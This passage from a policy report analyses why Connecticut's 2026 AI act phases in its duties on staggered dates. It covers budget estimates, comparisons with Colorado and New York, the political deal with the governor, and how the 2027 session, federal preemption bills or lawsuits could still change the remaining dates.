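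### Agencies and the state budget

The Labor Department, the Department of Consumer Protection, the economic development department and the Office of Workforce Strategy each told the committee that the governor's budget did not cover some of their work under the bill. If money determined the schedule, expensive programs should start later than cheap ones.

The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis, the legislature's budget staff, estimated the cost of the final text on April 22. The table gives its first-year figures, including staff benefits where they apply:

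| Work | First-year cost | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General's enforcement staff | $677,415 | October 1, 2026 |
| State agencies' AI inventory and standards | $514,840 | October 1, 2026 |
| University study of AI and the workforce | $200,000 to $500,000 | May 27, 2026 |
| AI cooperation among universities | $150,000 | July 1, 2026 |
| Pilot of independent checks on AI | $141,820 | July 1, 2027 |
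| Plan for a regulatory sandbox | None | July 1, 2027 |

The most expensive work starts in 2026, and a plan that costs nothing is put off until July 2027. That is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the legislature had staggered the dates for budget reasons. The early deadline for the workforce study may also have raised its cost, because the office expected the university to hire a consultant "given the study's scope and deadline".

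The staggered dates also did not reduce the cost estimate for the Attorney General's office. The budget staff expected the office to need seven more employees: three lawyers, two technology analysts, a program manager and a paralegal. They counted nine months of costs in the first fiscal year because they treated all the relevant sections as starting on October 1, 2026. But the chatbot rules start three months later, and employers don't owe any notices until the following fiscal year.

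The budget estimate shows no savings from delaying the pilot of independent checks. Senate Amendment A moved the pilot's start from October 2026 to July 1, 2027, the first day of a fiscal year, which could suggest a budget motive. But the budget staff still counted $100,000 in salary for the year before the pilot begins. Their first-year figure for staff benefits across the whole bill, $328,519, is also the same as in the Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis's note on Maroney's earlier amendment, which had the pilot starting in October. The department may have needed the time for other reasons, such as writing an application process.

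Lawmakers cut the bill's cost mostly by dropping or shrinking programs. The first-year costs in the Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis's note on the file copy total about $4.3 million, compared with $1.7 million to $2 million for the final text. Removing the health program alone saved $2 million. The Department of Consumer Protection's costs, excluding benefits, fell from $783,055 to $100,000 after the Attorney General took over its enforcement work and the pilot replaced its safe harbor program.

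The Appropriations Committee, which reviews spending, also left the dates unchanged. It received the bill on April 15 and approved it two days later without a new text, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Bill History* (2026).

Agencies' readiness explains the dates of a few minor duties. Four state offices must start advertising the AI Academy on January 1, 2027, the day after the deadline for establishing it. The Labor Department had asked to discuss the date of its notice to people who claim unemployment benefits. That notice costs only $1,000, so the academy's deadline is a more likely reason for the date than money. However, the layoff question began in October 2026, even though the Labor Commissioner has to prescribe how employers answer it. Lawmakers would have had an obvious reason to postpone that question if they had been waiting for agencies to be ready.

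The social media date has no clear budget reason either. The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis found that House Bill 5037 would cost the state nothing. In its note on the final act, the office says only that the Department of Consumer Protection may need more staff if there are many violations.

### Start dates in other states

Companies that operate nationally might prefer Connecticut's rules to start on the same day as similar rules in other states. January 1, 2027, looks like such a date because Colorado's law on automated decisions and New York's law on chatbots and minors both start that day. California's rules on automated decisions start that month.

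Connecticut and Colorado probably share a January start date by coincidence. Colorado's law covers employment decisions, while Connecticut's January date applies to chatbots, and Connecticut's employment notices start nine months after Colorado's rules. Connecticut is also unlikely to have copied the date because, according to an alert by the law firm Holland & Knight, Colorado amended its law on May 15, 2026, two weeks after the Connecticut House had passed its bill.

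New York's law is a closer match because it has the same subject and date. But the chatbot date was already in Connecticut's file copy on April 2, and no published statement links the two. January 1 is also a common start date for laws, so two states could easily choose it independently. The alert lists eight other states with laws on similar chatbots, but there is no single date among them to match, since general chatbot laws in California and New York were already in force in 2026.

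Senator Paul Cicarella, the senior Senate Republican on the General Law Committee, reportedly said that the chatbot protections followed steps other states had taken. His remark concerned the content of the protections, not their start dates. New York's rules for social media feeds begin on January 25, 2027, more than 11 months before Connecticut's.

### A concession to the governor and business

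Governor Lamont's veto threat stopped the 2025 bill, and CT Mirror reports that he had long worried about harming businesses and innovation. The 2026 bill passed after he and Maroney reached a deal. A later start is an easy concession to offer because it gives companies more time while keeping the duty. The start date for the main duties on employers moved later with each attempt.

Delay does not appear to have been part of the final deal. Most company dates did not move later between the file copy of April 2 and the amendment of April 21, and the provenance duty moved a year earlier. The exception is the separate notice under discrimination law, which lawmakers largely merged into the later employment notice.

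The bill's substance changed more. The amended version no longer required employers to explain adverse decisions, for instance, and it added the governor's social media proposal. The news site reported that the amendments "seem aimed at" winning Lamont's support. Several House Republicans said the bill now met many of their concerns about small businesses, but the article does not connect this to the dates.

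The governor's own priorities also have late dates. The social media rules already had their 2028 date in House Bill 5037, and the Connecticut General Assembly's report on that bill lists Lamont as a sponsor, together with the committee and Attorney General Tong. The date was therefore in place before anyone needed to win his approval for the combined bill. He may have chosen a late date to give platforms time, but such a date would not be a concession to him.

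CBIA's position is ambiguous. It asked for more time in March, and employers got a start date about 17 months after the Senate vote. But its April article still called the rules "costly new compliance obligations", so the date did not win its support. The committee could have agreed to more time when it revised the bill in March, before the file copy existed. If so, this explanation is stronger for the employment notices than the April changes suggest.

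### Objections to staggered dates

At the committee's hearing, several advocates described harms that were already happening. John Murphy, a professor at the University of Connecticut, called chatbot safeguards urgent and employment disclosures "reasonable and overdue". Garrett Xu, of a student AI ethics group at Brown University, objected to companies treating children as "beta testers" for emotional experiences. No advocate in the committee's report on the hearing objects to a particular start date, but if they are right about the harms, people remain exposed to them each month before a rule starts. For example, Connecticut's safety protocol will not yet protect a teenager who tells a chatbot in November 2026 that she wants to die.

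One argument for the later dates is that companies need time to build safeguards that work. A crisis detector released in a hurry might miss real warning signs or send so many false alarms that users ignore them. Existing laws also apply in the meantime. Bankers and health insurers pointed out at the hearing that the Attorney General had already said the state's discrimination laws cover AI.

These replies are more convincing for chatbots than for employment notices. Existing discrimination law does not require an employer to tell a rejected applicant that software ranked her, and an employer does not obviously need 16 months to write a notice. Lawmakers could have required large employers to start in January 2027 and given small ones more time. The political reply is stronger, because the 2024 and 2025 bills had earlier dates and never became law, so a late date may have been better than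 another failed bill.

Staggered dates are more of a burden than a single date, because a company with several products has to prepare for Connecticut's rules repeatedly. Still, no business group in the committee's report asked for a single start date. CBIA wanted longer timelines, and the trade group NetChoice complained about different rules in different states.

Suppose a company uses software to screen job applicants and sells a chatbot that also makes images and has two million monthly users. It had to change its subscription terms and its image generator by October 1, 2026. It must have chatbot safeguards by January 1, 2027, and notices for applicants by October 1, 2027. If it also runs a feed of users' posts, it has a fourth deadline, January 1, 2028. Its lawyers have to review the product each time, and its designers may have to change the same sign-up screen twice. The schedule is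 also easy to misread, and several law firms' guides give wrong dates.

A single date would also have had drawbacks. Starting everything on October 1, 2026 would have given employers a year less to prepare and platforms 15 months less, while starting everything on January 1, 2028 would have delayed the chatbot rules by a year. A company that would rather do the work once can still meet all its duties by the first date.

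Many local businesses have only one date to prepare for. A restaurant that uses software to screen applicants, but sells no AI product and runs no social platform, has to create its first new notices by October 1, 2027. A single earlier date for the whole act would have given that restaurant less time to prepare without saving it anything.

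## What could change the dates still to come

Connecticut lawmakers can postpone, rewrite or repeal a duty before it takes effect, Congress can override it, and a court can stop the state from enforcing it. Eleven of the act's 39 sections are not yet law. The requirement to give employment notices is already law, but nobody has to comply with it until October 2027. As of early December 2026, no confirmed change has moved any of these dates.

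### The 2027 legislative session

The General Assembly's next regular session runs from January 6 to June 9, 2027. The chatbot rules start five days before it opens, so only a special session in December could postpone them, and there is no sign of one on this subject. Lawmakers could amend them later in the year, but operators would have to comply in the meantime.

The timing is much better for changing the employment notice requirements. The AI working group's report is due in the session's fourth week, and the session ends almost four months before those requirements begin on October 1. This is also the last regular session before the social media rules begin, because the 2028 session does not open until February.

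Lawmakers could postpone the notices by changing one date, October 1, 2027, which appears once in each of sections 8, 9 and 10. But to keep a cure period for the notices, they would also have to amend section 12, which limits it to violations on or before December 31, 2027. If they moved the notices to October 1, 2028 and left section 12 unchanged, the cure period would expire nine months before the first possible violation. The House made a similar mistake in 2025, when it delayed the social media bill without changing the deadline for the first report.

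Under Connecticut's default rule, an amendment with no effective date of its own would take effect on October 1, 2027, the same day the notices begin.

In the same session, lawmakers will write the state's next two-year budget, which affects the work that state agencies must start on July 1, 2027. If they don't fund the pilot of independent checks on AI models, the Department of Consumer Protection could lack the staff to carry out its duty.

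The only known possible change to the Act so far is in Public Act 26-100, which may have modified the subscription rule. That rule is already in force, so a change to it would not affect the dates still to come.

The few signals from lawmakers about 2027 point toward more regulation. 송 (2026), in *코네티컷 AI법 10월 시행…해고 때 AI 관련성 공개 의무, 챗봇 규제는 2027년부터*, reported for the South Korean news site Wikitree on October 2 that Connecticut lawmakers were already hinting at tougher AI rules. No bill to amend the act is confirmed. 송 also repeats another outlet's claim that the cure period runs until September 30, 2027, but that date does not come from an amendment. The act's date is December 31, and a cure period ending in September would be over before the notices began.

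A general postponement looks unlikely because the act passed both chambers by wide margins and Governor Lamont supported it. A delay limited to the employment notices seems more plausible, because the Connecticut Business and Industry Association has already asked for more time.

### Colorado's three start dates

Colorado is the clearest case of a state changing a major AI law before it took effect. Its 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions, much like the Connecticut bills that failed in 2024 and 2025. When Governor Jared Polis signed it, he expressed reservations about its impact on the technology industry and asked lawmakers to improve it before it took effect.

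| Colorado's decision | New start date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Law signed May 17, 2024 | February 1, 2026 | Original date |
| Postponement signed August 28, 2025 | June 30, 2026 | Lawmakers could not agree on a rewrite in a special session and wanted time to negotiate |
| Replacement signed May 14, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | No stated reason confirmed |

The start therefore moved by 11 months in all, and the 2024 version never took effect. The last move may have been practical. According to Wiley Rein's *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026), Colorado's attorney general has to adopt clarifying rules by January 1, 2027, the day the new law begins. (Holland & Knight dates the replacement to May 15, a day later than Wiley Rein and other accounts.)

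The replacement dropped the duty of care, the mandatory risk management programs and the annual impact assessments. Companies still have to tell people when software helps make an important decision about them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements.

Connecticut made much the same cuts before its act passed. The broad duty of care was in the bills that failed, and the employment part of the 2026 act consists mainly of notices, the kind of duty Colorado kept, so lawmakers have less left to remove. Copying Colorado's current law would add to Connecticut employers' duties, because that law now requires more in some respects, such as letting people seek human review of a decision or correct the data behind it.

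Governor Polis of Colorado wanted changes to his state's law from the day he signed it, whereas Governor Lamont of Connecticut got the changes he wanted before the vote. Colorado's law also had a single start date, so a dispute about any part delayed all of it. Connecticut's duties start on different dates, so the state could postpone the employment notices without changing the chatbot rules.

Connecticut's situation most resembles Colorado's in timing. Colorado left 20 months between signing and its first start date, which gave critics a full regular session and a special session to seek changes. In Connecticut, the gap is 16 months for the employment notices and 19 for the social media rules. Employers could also point to Colorado's cure period, the 60 days its attorney general must give a company to correct a violation, unless the violation is a recurring one. Connecticut's attorney general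 may decide not to give a company that time.

### What the executive order can and cannot do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It told the US attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also threatened states that have "onerous" AI laws with the loss of federal broadband money that does not pay for building networks.

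An executive order directs federal officials and cannot repeal a state law, so a chatbot company that ignored Connecticut's act because of the order would have no defense. Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, wrote four days after the signing that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". The act would lose its force only if Congress passed a statute that overrides it, which lawyers call preemption, or if a court found that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The task force can ask a court for such a ruling, but the court could refuse.

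The order can still pressure lawmakers by threatening lawsuits and lost funding. So far it has not deterred Connecticut, where Lamont signed the act more than five months after the order. Other states have also gone ahead with AI regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the administration has classed Connecticut's act as onerous or withheld any broadband money because of it.

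**Lawsuits.** The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's 2024 law. Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled, so nobody knows whether the department's arguments would have succeeded. Colorado lawmakers had been trying to agree on a rewrite since 2025, so the suits are weak evidence that federal pressure caused it.

No federal suit against Connecticut's act is known, but the Justice Department has sued the state over other matters. In August 2026, it challenged Connecticut's tuition and financial aid rules for immigrant students without permanent legal status (Chau 2026, *DOJ sues CT over in-state tuition for undocumented students*).

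**The Federal Trade Commission.** On July 1, 2026, the commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement about AI accuracy. The draft says that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that Colorado had repealed its law by then. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even a final statement would not bind a court, though the Justice Department could cite it.

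The commission's theory fits Connecticut's remaining duties poorly. The draft singles out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which could have required companies to change what their software produces. Connecticut's employment notice rules only require a company to describe its software. The chatbot rules do affect output, but one of them stops a chatbot from claiming to be human. The commission would struggle to call that rule a conflict, because it polices deception itself.

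### Bills in Congress

Congress, unlike the president, can preempt state AI laws, and it has considered doing so repeatedly since 2025. A failed moratorium proposed that year would have overridden nearly all state laws written specifically for AI and, in the words of LawAI, a legal research institute, replaced them "with essentially nothing". *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans circulated new language that November. In March 2026 the White House published a framework calling for a single national standard. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that no version of preemption can pass without support from both parties.

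The most developed attempt is a June 2026 draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have blocked some state laws for three years. The draft also covered whistleblowers and independent verification of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and Connecticut's act deals with both.

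Temporary preemption would not change the act's October 1, 2027 date, but it would stop the state from enforcing any duty that the federal law covered. Once the three years ended, the state could probably enforce that duty again without a new vote by the legislature.

Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), is more limited. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers to report incidents, undergo outside audits or disclose risks. It expressly keeps state laws that apply generally, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and states' rules on their own purchases. On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would favor states further by letting a state law survive if it protects people more than the federal law.

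Most of Connecticut's remaining duties would survive a bill like that. The social media rules and section 6 of the chatbot rules protect minors, and the employment notices fall on businesses that use software. Three provisions are less secure:

- **The anonymous reporting channel.** Large frontier developers are the bill's main subject, and a court might treat an internal channel for safety reports as part of incident reporting. Under a floor, Connecticut's rule would stand if federal law required no such channel. It could give way if federal law required one with stronger protections, but employees would then have the better version.
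- **The information that developers owe employers.** Section 8 of the act calls a company that makes hiring software a "developer". The bill probably has makers of large AI models in mind, but Broadband Breakfast asks whether the exceptions would hold if courts read that word broadly.
- **Chatbot safeguards for adults.** Section 5 protects users of every age, so the exception for minors does not cover all of it. A company that trains a model and also runs a chatbot on it is both a developer and a user of AI.

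Other bills could reach further. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn announced in March 2026 combines "one federal rulebook for AI" with federal requirements for chatbots, AI companions and platforms used by minors, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Such a law might override Connecticut's chatbot and social media rules, depending on its exceptions.

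None of this is likely to happen before the chatbot rules start. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will control the House from January, and Trump could veto a bill that leaves states too much room to regulate AI. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers are more willing to regulate AI but that passing a law may be slow.

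*Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of 26 states and territories, including Connecticut, wrote to congressional leaders on September 23 asking them to move faster on federal rules for the most advanced AI systems. A federal law could displace some of the duties that Attorney General Tong now enforces, unless it sets only minimum standards that states can exceed.

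### Which routes could affect each date

The table omits the executive order because the order cannot change any of the dates by itself. "Lawsuit" covers suits by the federal government or companies, including First Amendment challenges like those NetChoice has brought in other states.

| Date | Duty, deadline or end date | 2027 session | Act of Congress | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Set up AI Academy; expand inventory of state AI systems | Too late | Unlikely | Unlikely |
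| January 1, 2027 | Anonymous channel at large frontier developers | Only after it starts | Possible, but probably not before it starts | Possible |
| January 1, 2027 | AI companion rules | Only after they start | Depends on the bill; rules for minors are safer | Possible |
| January 1, 2027 | Workforce and science academy reports; publicity for the AI Academy | Too late to move the date | Unlikely | Unlikely |
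| February 1, 2027 | Working group's report | Possible, with under four weeks to act | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| July 1, 2027 | Start sandbox plan and data review; AI training partnerships | Yes, including through the budget | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| July 1, 2027 | Start pilot of independent checks | Yes, including through the budget | Possible, because federal bills cover the same subject | Unlikely |
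| October 1, 2027 | Employment notices | Yes | Unlikely for employers; less clear for developers | Possible |
| December 31, 2027 | Cutoff for the cure period | Yes | Only if Congress overrides the employment duties | Unlikely |
| January 1, 2028 | Sandbox recommendations; data review | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| January 1, 2028 | Social media rules | Yes | Depends on the bill | Most likely route |
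| March 1, 2028 | Platforms' first usage figures | Yes | Depends on the bill | Possible, as part of a suit over the social media rules |
| December 31, 2028 to June 30, 2030 | Evaluation, report and end of the pilot; end of the technology fellowship | Yes, as in later sessions | Possible for the pilot | Unlikely |
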